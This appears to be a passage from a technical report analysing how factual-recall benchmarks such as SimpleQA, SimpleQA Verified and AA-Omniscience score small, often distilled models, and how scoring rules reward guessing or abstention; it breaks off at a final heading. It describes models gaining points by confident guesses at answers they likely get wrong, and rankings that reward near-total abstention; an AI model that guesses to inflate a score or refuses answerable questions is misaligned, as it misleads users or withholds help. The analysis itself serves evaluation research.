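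In the report's main results table, Phi-4 scores 3.0 on SimpleQA, the lowest of the seven models. Phi-3 scores 7.6, Qwen 2.5 14B scores 5.4 and GPT-4o-mini scores 9.9. Phi-4's score is 3.7 after SFT, 2.9 after the first DPO round and 3.0 at the end of training. Abdin and colleagues describe these figures as F-scores, but they don't fit the shares above. Since *a* cannot exceed 1, an F-score is never lower than the share correct, so a model with 3.1% correct cannot have an F-score of 3.0. The printed number is probably the share correct. The score fell on either measure, and the developers acknowledge this. They say their base model had beaten Qwen's score, and they chose to give that up for what they considered better behaviour.

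The comparison cannot show how distillation affected abstention, because the base model had already learned from synthetic text in pretraining and, like most base models, hardly ever declined to answer. The figures do show that a student can learn to decline questions its teacher could answer, provided that someone first identifies which questions the student gets wrong.

### Why the F-score fell

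Suppose a model attempts an extra share *e* of the questions and gets a fraction *q* of them right. Its new F-score is

$$F' = \frac{2(c + qe)}{1 + a + e} = \frac{(1+a)\,F + e \cdot 2q}{1 + a + e}$$

which is a weighted average of the old F-score and 2*q*. It goes up whenever 2*q* is greater than *F*, or in other words whenever the chance of guessing right is better than *F*/2. For a model with an F-score of 5%, any guess with more than a 2.5% chance of being right is worth making.

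The first two rows of this table are invented students. The other two are results from Wei and colleagues.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 5% | 85% | 10% | 5.3% |
| Student B | 3% | 17% | 80% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | 8.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 8.2% |

Student B makes a fifth as many errors as Student A but scores lower. B would match A if it attempted another 70 questions in every 100 and got 2 of them right. That success rate of 2.9% is just above B's threshold of 2.5%, so the score would rise despite the 68 extra errors. Similarly, in the real pair, GPT-4o-mini gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Claude 3 Haiku but scored slightly higher.

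Wei and colleagues acknowledge the problem and credit Adam Kalai with pointing it out, but they describe it more mildly. They say the F-score gives a model a reason to guess when it is at least 50% sure of being right, and they prove that a guess with better than even odds raises the expected score whatever the counts are. This is true because the threshold for a worthwhile guess is *F*/2, and *F* cannot exceed 100%. But the threshold is close to 50% only for a model with a nearly perfect score. GPT-4o, with an F-score of 38.4% in their results, gains from any guess with more than a 19.2% chance of being right. The threshold is lower for models that know less, so the flaw is worst for small students.

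Phi-4's SFT data instead trained the model to refuse wherever the base model was usually wrong, which implies a threshold of around 50%. The training therefore discouraged answers that the F-score would have encouraged whenever the model's chance of being right was between about 3% and 50%. The totals support this. Attempts fell by 77.9 points and correct answers by 3.7, so the abandoned attempts had been right a little under 5% of the time. That accuracy is far too low to be useful to a user, but high enough for those attempts to raise the F-score.

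Wei and colleagues also suggest a score that avoids this loophole by subtracting a fixed number of points for each wrong answer. AA-Omniscience, the next case, applies that idea.

### Trouble near the floor

A student that scores 3% on SimpleQA has answered about 130 questions correctly. If distillation destroyed a fifth of its knowledge, it would lose 26 of those answers, or 0.6 of a percentage point, and the margin of error at that score is about half a point either way. Comparing the student with its starting model question by question helps, but 26 questions is still weak evidence. The test also consists of questions that at least one much larger model got wrong, so a small student could forget many ordinary facts without its score changing, because no question asks about them. SimpleQA is therefore far better at detecting a change in willingness to answer, which can move the counts by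 tens of points, than a loss of knowledge.

Near-zero accuracy also makes calibration hard to measure. Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence with each answer. All of the models overstated it, and GPT-4o-mini was less well calibrated than GPT-4o. When a student gets almost everything wrong, accuracy is close to zero in every confidence bin, so the ECE is close to the student's average confidence. The ECE then gives almost no information about whether the student is more confident in its few correct answers.

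Grading errors also matter more when scores are near zero. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader on only two. But if a grader accepted one wrong answer in every hundred, Student A, with 85% wrong, would gain 0.85 points on a true score of 5%, while Student B would gain 0.17. Even slight leniency favours the model that guesses more. The grader can also be too strict. When a third annotator answered 1,000 of the questions, the grader marked 56 of the answers wrong, but 15 of those were right.

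From that exercise, Wei and colleagues also estimated that about 3% of the questions are faulty. Some are ambiguous, for example about whether a distance is by road or by air, and on others the sources conflict. These faults have little effect on a student that scores 3%, because it loses about one correct answer for every thirty faulty questions, which lowers its score by roughly 0.1 percentage points. Repetition is a more serious fault. The set has 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, nearly as many as our student gets right in total, so being slightly better at guessing those dates would look like wider knowledge.

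The not-attempted count also has a weakness, because it includes more than refusals. If the reference answer is 120,000, the grader's instructions classify "around 100k" as not attempted because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference. A reply cut off by a length limit before the answer also meets the definition. A student model that became vaguer or more long-winded during distillation could therefore appear to have become more cautious. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, avoid part of this problem by having the model abstain with one fixed phrase and counting empty or cut-off replies as errors. With SimpleQA's grader, researchers can read a sample of the replies marked not attempted and count how many decline to answer.

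### SimpleQA Verified

Several of these faults were in the questions or the grading instructions, and Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) set out to fix them in *SimpleQA Verified*. They cut the 4,326 questions to 1,000. They allowed only one question per source document, removed near-duplicates, and evened out the topics and types of answer (a third of the original questions had asked for a date). They also dropped questions whose sources disagreed, and about 800 whose source websites had opted out of AI training.

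The new grader accepts numerical answers within a stated range instead of requiring an exact match. For example, the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 is 8,282, and the grader accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Each reply was also graded ten times to find cases where the old grader was inconsistent, which included soft refusals. Asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department, a model replied that the show never gives the exact number. The reference answer is 7. That reply could count as an abstention or as a false claim about the show, and the old grader's results varied between the two.

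The new instructions contain more examples of ways to decline. They also count a reply that lists several guesses without choosing one as not attempted, whereas the original instructions counted it as incorrect. A student that tends to list guesses will therefore have a lower error rate under the new instructions even if its replies are the same, so a student and its starting model should always be graded with the same version.

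None of this raised small models' very low scores. Haas and colleagues made the test easier by removing faulty questions, then made it harder again by favouring questions that leading models got wrong. The thirteen models they tested scored about the same on average as on the original. The new test has only 1,000 questions, so our student with 3% correct has just 30 right answers. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a later test of the same sort, with questions chosen to reflect what many users ask about and answers that appear in Wikipedia. These questions are more natural for a small model, but the developers again kept only those that were hard for models.

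### Why an easier test is needed as well

Wei and colleagues regard TriviaQA as too easy for the best models, but that makes it useful for testing a small student. If the starting model answers half of the questions correctly, it has plenty of knowledge to lose, and a drop of a few points is easy to see. An easier test also shows when a student declines too often. A small student can decline nearly every question on SimpleQA and get a very low error rate while losing few correct answers, whereas on TriviaQA it would be declining questions that its starting model answered correctly.

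Abdin and colleagues give TriviaQA results only for pretrained models, so we don't know how many questions the finished Phi-4 declined that its base model could have answered. The fall from 6.8% to 3.1% correct on SimpleQA suggests there were some, although part of that drop must be lucky guesses that Phi-4 no longer made. Phi-4's refusal training also used TriviaQA questions, so a different set of easy questions would be a fairer test of Phi-4.

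The same method can do well on one of the two kinds of test and poorly on the other. Terven and colleagues left Qwen3-14B unchanged and trained a separate selector on TriviaQA questions to decide whether to show each of the model's answers. Compared with a filter based on the model's own confidence, the selector showed answers to more TriviaQA questions (30.9% versus 20.2%), and a smaller share of those answers were wrong (14.5% versus 23.0%). The selector also did better than the filter on NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions, but showing no answers at all would have scored higher under a measure that penalised errors. They graded answers by exact matching, though a partial check by hand supported the TriviaQA result.

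### Small models since Phi-4

Phi-4 is two years old, and its scores don't show what a small model can do today, but later results show the same trade-off. Haas and colleagues published the share of questions each model attempted on SimpleQA Verified, and the wrong-answer figures below are calculated from their data.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 23.0% | 73.5% | 3.5% | 23.4% |
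| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 10.2% | 32.0% | 57.8% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 10.2% | 73.8% | 16.0% | 11.1% |

GPT-5 Mini gave fewer correct answers than o4-mini and less than a third as many wrong ones, and its F-score was 1.2 points higher. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite have the same accuracy, but the one that guessed less gave 42 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and scored 3.3 points higher. The F-score therefore gives some credit for avoiding errors, but not much. Haas and colleagues do not say how these models were trained, so the table shows how much small models differ in how often they guess, but not whether distillation is the cause.

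Publishing all three counts is still not standard practice, though OpenAI did so for gpt-5-thinking-mini in 2025. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) points out that four of the benchmarks most used to rank models, including MMLU and GSM8K, give no credit for declining to answer, and asks for abstention rates to be reported alongside accuracy. Microsoft published Phi-4's abstention rate in a chart well into its report, but the results table near the front gives only the score of 3.0.

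## AA-Omniscience, which subtracts points for wrong answers

In November 2025 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis released AA-Omniscience, a fact test built around a score that penalises wrong answers. This kind of score gives 1 point for a correct answer, nothing for an abstention and minus *L* points for a wrong answer. It can rise when a model learns to abstain, even if other measures fall. Phi-4's F-score on SimpleQA fell when its developers trained it to decline questions it could not answer. With *L* = 1, its penalised score on the same test would have risen from 6.8 − 90.0 = −83.2 per 100 questions for the base model to 3.1 − 15.8 = −12.7 for the final model.

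### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a model has a chance *q* of answering a question correctly. If it answers, its expected score is

$$q \cdot 1 - (1-q) \cdot L$$

and if it abstains, its score is zero. Answering therefore pays only when

$$q > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

| Penalty *L* | Answering pays above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 9 | 90% |

The formula also gives the value of *L* for a chosen confidence threshold. Someone who wants answers only when they are at least 90% likely to be right should set *L* at 0.9/0.1 = 9. Ravikumar credits the rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system should reject an input.

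The break-even point here depends only on *L*, so it is the same for every model. Under the F-score, it was half the model's own score, so weak models gained from guesses that were very unlikely to be right.

The same condition applies to a whole test. A model that gets a share *c* of the questions right and a share *w* wrong scores *c* − *Lw*, which is above zero only if more than *L*/(1+*L*) of its answers are right. A model that abstains from every question scores zero whatever the penalty, so any model with a negative score would have done better by never answering.

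### Questions and grades

AA-Omniscience had 6,000 questions at its release, on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. One question is which type of error JavaScript throws when a program uses the delete operator on super.prop. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to write the questions from authoritative publications, then to revise or remove those that were ambiguous or depended on one particular source. They also tested the questions on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. They acknowledge that questions worded by GPT-5 may suit models from the GPT-5 family, and that many of the sources come from English-speaking countries.

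Models answer from memory, without tools. They are told to give just the answer and that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong, but they are not told the penalty. Gemini 2.5 Flash compares each reply with a reference answer and grades it as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question is about the energy content of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, and the reference answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partly correct, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain, the grade is not attempted.

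With *c* correct answers, *p* partly correct, *i* incorrect and *a* abstentions, the three measures are

$$\text{Index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The index is thus a penalised score with *L* = 1, and ranges from −100 to 100. A partly correct answer neither gains nor loses a point, but it still counts in all three denominators, so it has the same effect as an abstention. If a student model became vaguer during distillation and said "25" where it used to say "28.0", its index and hallucination rate would improve without it declining any more questions.

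The line between the grades is not always clear. In the examples given to the grader, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference is 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partly correct when the reference is 28. Answering "1.5" instead of "1.5.0" for a NumPy version is incorrect, and the stated reason is that the reply is incomplete. A hedged guess can avoid the penalty. In one example, the model replies that it does not know who proposed a philosophical thought experiment but that it could have been either of two people, and this is graded as not attempted. A student that learned to introduce all its guesses this way would neither lose nor gain points.

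### The launch results

The hallucination rate is easy to confuse with the error rate. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right, so the error rate is

$$\text{Error rate} = \text{hallucination rate} \times (1 - \text{accuracy})$$

GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. It therefore answered 81% of the remaining 61% incorrectly, or about 49% of all questions, and its index was about 39 − 49 = −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, answered only 16% correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it answered about 22% incorrectly and its index was about −6. The wrong answers and the last three indexes in the table come from the same calculation.

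| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | about −10 |

The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives Haiku's hallucination rate as 26% in one place and 28% in another. A rate of 28% would lower Haiku's index to between −7 and −8, which is still higher than GPT-5's.

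Excluding partly correct answers, 44% of GPT-5's answers and 42% of Haiku's were right, so a user could trust an answer from either model about equally. Haiku has the better index because it gave fewer than half as many answers, and a model loses points on average by answering when fewer than half of its answers are right. Haiku's choice of which questions to answer did help somewhat, since it can answer far fewer questions correctly than GPT-5 and would not have reached 42% by choosing questions at random.

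Only three of the 36 models at launch scored above zero, so a model that never answered would have ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues accept this as a limitation but note that no real model came close to never answering. The most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

The hallucination rate can also make a student look more reliable than its starting model only because the student has lost knowledge. Suppose the starting model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 40. Its hallucination rate is 20/60, or 33%. Suppose the student loses 20 facts in distillation and now declines those questions. It still gives 20 wrong answers, but its rate is 20/80, or 25%. The index gets worse, falling from 20 to 0.

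### Version 1.1

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had published for developers. It also added new questions and corrected old ones that were ambiguous or wrong. GPT-5.6 Luna now grades the answers. The index is now called the Net Score, but it still gives right and wrong answers equal and opposite weight. Partly correct answers still count in the denominator of the hallucination rate.

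Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* notes that most models score lower on the new version because the easy questions were removed. A student model tested on version 1.1 would therefore seem to have got worse if its starting model was tested on version 1. The best models still score far above the always-abstain baseline now, with Gemini 4 Carbon leading at a Net Score of 54.

The company also includes the test in its overall Intelligence Index, but uses accuracy and the hallucination rate instead of the Net Score. Accuracy counts for 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. Under these weights, a model that never answered would score 5.0 points, compared with 4.9 for GPT-5 and 5.3 for Haiku based on the launch figures. For a model that answers almost nothing, an extra answer with chance *q* of being right raises the total if 10*q* is greater than 5(1 − *q*),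 so the break-even chance is one in three. The break-even chance would be the same if a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost half a point.

### A small model that almost never answers

In September 2026, while version 1 was still in use, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page listed MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters from the Chinese lab OpenBMB, as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. The next lowest was 12%. A Hugging Face user asked the developers how such a small model could beat the leading ones and suggested that it might be an almost ideal tool for retrieving knowledge. OpenBMB replied that the figure was not necessarily a mistake, but that a small model can achieve it by frequently refusing to answer, so the hallucination rate has to be read together with the answer rate and accuracy.

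Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) puts its index at −1. This is enough to work out its accuracy. Writing *A* for accuracy, *H* for the hallucination rate and *I* for the index divided by 100,

$$A = \frac{I + H}{1 + H}$$

With *I* = −0.01 and *H* = 0.01, accuracy works out to zero, but both published figures are rounded, so the true accuracy could be as high as about 1%, or 60 of the 6,000 questions. The negative index means the model gave more wrong answers than right ones. Even with the most favourable rounding, only about 40% of its few answers were correct, although it had the best hallucination rate on the list.

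Unlike MiniCPM5-1B, its competitors with under two billion parameters answer most questions instead of abstaining. Qwen3.5 0.8B scored −89, MiniCPM-V 4.6 1.3B scored −85 and Exaone 4.0 1.2B scored −83. A model that scores −89 must get at least 89% of the questions wrong and can get at most 5.5% right. MiniCPM5-1B scored 88 points higher than Qwen3.5 0.8B, although their accuracy can differ by no more than about 5 or 6 points.

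Artificial Analysis (2026) gives more detail for some slightly larger models. It reports accuracy and the index for Qwen3.5 9B, and the other figures in that model's row follow from those two.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-1B (non-reasoning) | 1% at most | 1.5% at most | 1% | −1 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 8% | 20% | 22% | −12 |
| Qwen3.5 9B (reasoning) | 16% | 69% | 82% | −53 |

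Among these three models, the index falls as the share of all questions answered correctly rises. gpt-oss-20b, which has more parameters than any of them, scored −63. MiniCPM5-2B was more selective than Qwen3.5 9B, attempting 29% of the questions, and got about 28% of its answers right, compared with about 19% for Qwen3.5 9B. But 28% is still well below the 50% needed to gain points, and MiniCPM5-2B would have scored 12 points higher by abstaining on every question.

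In its article on hallucination, OpenAI argues that a small model can sometimes recognize its limits more easily than a larger one. A model with no knowledge of Māori can decline every question in Māori, whereas a model with some knowledge has to estimate its confidence in each answer. MiniCPM5-1B is closer to the first case, since almost every question on the test is beyond it and declining is nearly always right. Its results are therefore very weak evidence of whether it would also decline questions that it could answer.

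### Which of these models are distilled

OpenBMB documents distillation for both of its MiniCPM5 models. The model card *MiniCPM5 1B* describes training separate teachers for mathematics, code, answering questions from memory, writing and other areas, using SFT and then reinforcement learning. On-policy distillation then combined the teachers' skills in a single model. *MiniCPM5 2B* describes the same method with 16 expert models as teachers.

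These teachers are specialists, and OpenBMB does not describe them as larger than the student. It describes distilling them "back into one release model", which suggests that they began as copies of it. If so, they would have little factual knowledge that the student lacked, and the imitation hypothesis would predict little extra guessing. A teacher that had learned when to decline could also pass on refusals that suited the student. That might explain why MiniCPM5-1B is so cautious, but the caution could equally have come from SFT. OpenBMB reports gains from reinforcement learning and distillation together in mathematics, code and following instructions, not in factual recall.

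Artificial Analysis' comparisons include Qwen, Exaone, Ling and gpt-oss models but do not describe how their developers trained them. The models' low scores are evidence that small models often guess, but not that distillation causes the guessing.

### SimpleQA rescored

We can apply a penalty to any test for which all three counts are published. Ravikumar did this in 2026 for eight models from the original SimpleQA paper, with *L* set to 1 and 2. The *L* = 0.5 column below uses the same counts.

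| Model | Correct | Wrong | *L* = 0.5 | *L* = 1 | *L* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 18.7 | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 7.8 | −22.6 | −83.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 10.9 | −7.2 | −43.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 36.9% | 5.1 | −13.4 | −50.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | −36.7 | −81.9 | −172.4 |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 63.4% | −23.6 | −55.3 | −118.7 |
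| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | −4.0 | −13.6 | −32.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | −4.7 | −14.5 | −34.1 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o ranks second on accuracy but sixth at *L* = 1, behind Claude 3 Haiku, which attempted only a quarter of the questions. Always abstaining would score higher than all eight models at *L* = 1 because none reached the break-even point. o1-preview came closest, with 47% of its answers right.

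At *L* = 2 the two Claude models with the fewest correct answers take the top two places because they attempt the fewest questions and so lose the fewest points. They are no better at choosing what to answer, as fewer than a quarter of their attempts were right. When every model is below the break-even point, a penalised ranking mainly shows which models abstained most, and developers who followed it would train models not to answer. At *L* = 0.5, where an answer needs only a one-in-three chance of being right to break even, the four most accurate models score above zero and the ranking again reflects factual knowledge.

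The difference between gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini does not depend on a severe penalty. On the SimpleQA figures that OpenAI reported, o4-mini leads by 24 to 22 with no penalty. At *L* = 1, its 75% of wrong answers bring it down to −51, while gpt-5-thinking-mini, with 26% wrong, scores −4. The two tie when

$$22 - 26L = 24 - 75L$$

which gives a penalty of about 0.04. In other words, o4-mini is the better choice only for someone who would want an answer with a 4% chance of being right.

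OpenAI uses the comparison to argue that developers should change the scoring of the main benchmarks, not just add a few tests that penalise errors, because hundreds of tests that count only correct answers would still reward guessing. The company points out that some school and university entrance exams have long deducted marks for wrong answers to discourage guessing.

### Is the penalty arbitrary?

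One objection to a penalised score is that someone has to choose *L*, and the choice can decide which model scores highest. A wrong answer isn't necessarily as bad as a right answer is good. A wrong drug dose may do far more harm than the right one does good, while a wrong guess in a pub quiz does no harm. Jackson and colleagues call their penalty harsh and suggest that a later version might use half a point. Under that rule, a model that answered every question and got half of them right would score 25 instead of 0.

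That change would reverse one of the launch results. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku tie at a penalty of about 0.83 points per error. At half a point per error, GPT-5 would lead with a score of about 14 to Haiku's 5. At two points per error, Haiku would lead with about −28 to GPT-5's −60.

Ravikumar replies that a benchmark should publish results over a range of penalties, so that readers can find the one that fits how harmful wrong answers are in their own use. One such range covers every scheme that gives fixed points for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer, a quarter of a point for an abstention and nothing for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 25%, and the test ranks models exactly as a penalty of one third would. The penalties at which models swap ranks are often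 more informative than any single score. Qwen3.5 9B beats MiniCPM5-2B only if the penalty is below about 0.16, and MiniCPM5-2B beats a model that never answers only if it is below about 0.4.

The reply is convincing for reporting, and anyone can calculate the scores from the three counts. But as Ravikumar also acknowledges, the models answered only once and rescoring does not change their answers, so the scores can't show whether a model would have been more careful under a penalty of 9. To find out, the evaluator would need the model's confidence in each answer, or would have to state the penalty in the prompt, as researchers have done with the OLMo and Tülu models.

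### What caused the errors

A penalised score combines two of the effects that distillation can have, loss of knowledge and a greater willingness to guess. Take the invented starting model from the earlier example about accuracy, and compare two students built from it:

| | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Score at *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30 | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| Student that guesses more | 30 | 60 | 10 | −30 |
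| Student that has forgotten facts | 10 | 40 | 50 | −30 |

Both students' scores fall by 40 points, but only one student declines to answer less often. Reporting the scores over a range of penalties would distinguish the students, because they differ in their numbers of correct and wrong answers. But without the starting model's results, we still cannot tell whether a student that guesses on 90% of the questions learned to do so from its teacher or already did so before distillation.

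AA-Omniscience records whether a model answered but not how confident it was. The index therefore also doesn't measure calibration in the sense used for ECE, although Jackson and colleagues describe it as capturing knowledge calibration.

Anyone could test how the training after SFT changed MiniCPM5-1B, because OpenBMB has released the pretrained and SFT checkpoints as well as the final model. Running the SFT checkpoint and the final model on the 600 public questions from version 1, and comparing their replies question by question, would show whether the model already tended to decline after SFT. The comparison would not separate the effect of distillation from that of the reinforcement learning that produced the teachers. It would reveal a large change in abstention but not a loss of knowledge, because a model with 1% accuracy would answer only about six of the 600 questions correctly.

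## OLMo and Tülu models told the penalty for a wrong answer

In the paper behind OpenAI's article on hallucination, Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt, so that a model can abstain more when the penalty is higher. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this on small models whose developers publish their training data, including OLMo 3, OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 from the Allen Institute for AI. OLMo 3 declined 20% of a set of hard questions when the prompt gave no threshold, and nearly 90% when it gave one. But raising the threshold did not make it decline more, and at the lower of the two thresholds, every answer it gave was wrong.

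### The open rubric

Kalai and colleagues show that on a test that gives credit only for correct answers, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes about the answer. For example, a guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning credit, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, including GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench, nine mark answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, has a model grade replies from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair reply containing a hallucination.

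Kalai and colleagues' remedy is to add a sentence to each question that tells the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and that a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With that penalty, a model that is exactly *t* confident scores the same on average whether it answers or abstains. A mistake loses 3 points at a threshold of 0.75 (the 2025 preprint misprints this as 2) and 9 points at 0.9. A single model given this information could be best under every penalty by adjusting how often it answers, which they call behavioural calibration. An evaluator can check it by counting right and wrong answers at several thresholds, without asking the model how confident it is.

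The rule in the version that *Nature* published in 2026 gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and *t* for an abstention. Subtracting *t* from each and dividing by 1 − *t* turns these into 1, −*t*/(1 − *t*) and 0, so both versions reward the same decisions. As Moon reports, the *Nature* paper tested four leading models of the time on all of SimpleQA. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 each would have scored higher by never answering. The scores below are points per question, and a model that always abstains scores zero.

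| Model | Score at 0.75 | Score at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 |

Gemini 3 Pro had the best score at 0.75 and the worst at 0.9. We would expect this from a model that knows many of the answers but becomes only a little more cautious when the penalty triples.

### How much of the training data stronger models wrote

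Moon tested the 7-billion-parameter Instruct version of OLMo 3, which went through two rounds of SFT. The first used about 2.27 million answers with written-out reasoning. According to the counts in *Olmo 3* (2025), Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote about 78% of them and DeepSeek R1 about 12%. Nearly all the rest came from two published collections of mathematics and code. The second round used about 2.15 million examples without reasoning. The developers replaced older answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1, and had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 write many of the tool-use examples, but they do not report how many of the 2.15 million each model wrote. After SFT came preference training on about 260,000 pairs of replies, then reinforcement learning. In many of the preference pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the better reply and the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the worse one.

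OLMo 3 is therefore a distilled model. However, about 72% of the first round was mathematics, science and code, where a student can learn methods that work on new problems. Only 4% was general chat. A student has fewer chances to learn to guess at obscure facts from such data than from the ChatGPT conversations of 2023. Some of the tool-use examples show a model refusing because it lacks information, which may have taught OLMo 3 to abstain.

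The evidence on the other two models, OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, is thinner. The OLMo 3 developers started from OLMo 2's data and replaced the answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so OLMo 2 presumably trained on those answers. For both OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, GPT-4o chose between replies from a pool of models to create the preference data, and Moon notes that the two models' post-training recipes are nearly the same. Stronger models therefore wrote some of the data for both, but *Olmo 3* does not report how much.

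### Two hundred questions, two thresholds

Moon gave each finished model 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, first with no threshold and then with thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9. Moon stated each threshold in an added line that followed the wording in *Nature*. At 0.75, Moon told the model that it should abstain if its probability of being correct was below 75% and that abstaining would count as 75% correct. Moon also included SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face.

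| Model | Abstained, no threshold | Abstained at 0.75 | Abstained at 0.9 | Score at 0.75 | Score at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 20% | 88% | 86% | −0.36 | −1.17 |
| OLMo 2 | 2% | 11% | 12% | −2.47 | −7.33 |
| Tülu 3 | 4% | 24% | 22% | −1.95 | −6.17 |
| SmolLM3 | 6% | 18% | 20% | −2.27 | −6.65 |

At 0.75, OLMo 3 abstained 176 times and gave 24 answers, all of them wrong, at a cost of 3 points each:

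$$\frac{0 \times 1 - 24 \times 3}{200} = -0.36$$

At 0.9, the published figures imply that the model gave 27 answers, one of them right, for a score of (1 − 26 × 9)/200 = −1.17. The score is about three times as bad because the penalty tripled and the model behaved almost exactly as before.

None of the four models abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75, and Tülu 3 abstained slightly less. With only 200 questions, the 95% interval for OLMo 3's change runs from −5.5 to +2.5 percentage points, so the test could have missed a small rise but not a large one. The jump from 20% to 88% is too large to be due to chance.

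### Abstaining more and abstaining selectively

A model abstains selectively if it declines the questions it would get wrong and answers the ones it would get right, which should raise the share of its answers that are correct. Refusal training made Phi-4 abstain somewhat selectively on SimpleQA, where that share rose from 7% to 16%.

OLMo 3's did not rise. With no threshold it gave about 160 answers, about 12 of them right. At 3 points per error, those replies would have scored

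$$\frac{12 - 148 \times 3}{200} = -2.16$$

so the threshold improved its score a great deal. But suppose OLMo 3 had thrown away answers at random until 24 were left. On average 1.8 of them would have been right and 22.2 wrong, for a score of −0.32, which is slightly better than the −0.36 it got. The whole improvement can come from answering less, with no skill in choosing what to answer. Nor do the figures show that it chose worse than at random, since a random 24 of those answers would include no right ones about one time in eight.

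Ravikumar argues that a model with miscalibrated confidence is not abstaining below the intended threshold, however often it abstains. Ravikumar therefore wants benchmarks to publish a Brier score alongside the abstention rate and the penalised score. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the model's confidence in an answer and the result, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

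Moon examined selection on a larger and easier set of 1,000 questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, whose subjects range from famous to obscure. The study tested 12 checkpoints, three from each model's training. When the prompt told them never to abstain, they answered between 35% and 61% of the questions correctly, so they had much more knowledge to draw on when choosing which questions to answer. At a threshold of 0.75, all 12 still scored below zero.

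The models could also partly distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. Moon showed each model its own answer in a new conversation, asked whether it was correct, and recorded the probability of "True". For the finished OLMo 3, this signal had an AUROC of 0.81. Moon then compared the questions each model declined with an equal number chosen for their low probability of "True". On average, the models' choices lost about 7 more right answers per 100 abstentions. Individual results ranged from 29 fewer to 19 more, and the average changed to 1 or 15 depending on how Moon handled answers that changed between prompts, so this is weak evidence that the models failed to use the signal when abstaining.

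An evaluator can also decide for the model whether to answer. Moon used graded answers to convert the probability of "True" into an estimated chance of being right, and withheld every answer whose estimate fell below the threshold. This let through answers to 46% of the questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. The number of answers has to fall as the threshold rises, but the score can still be poor. When Moon calibrated the method on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, it let through too many wrong answers, and at 0.75 it scored worse than never answering.

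### The wording mattered more than the number

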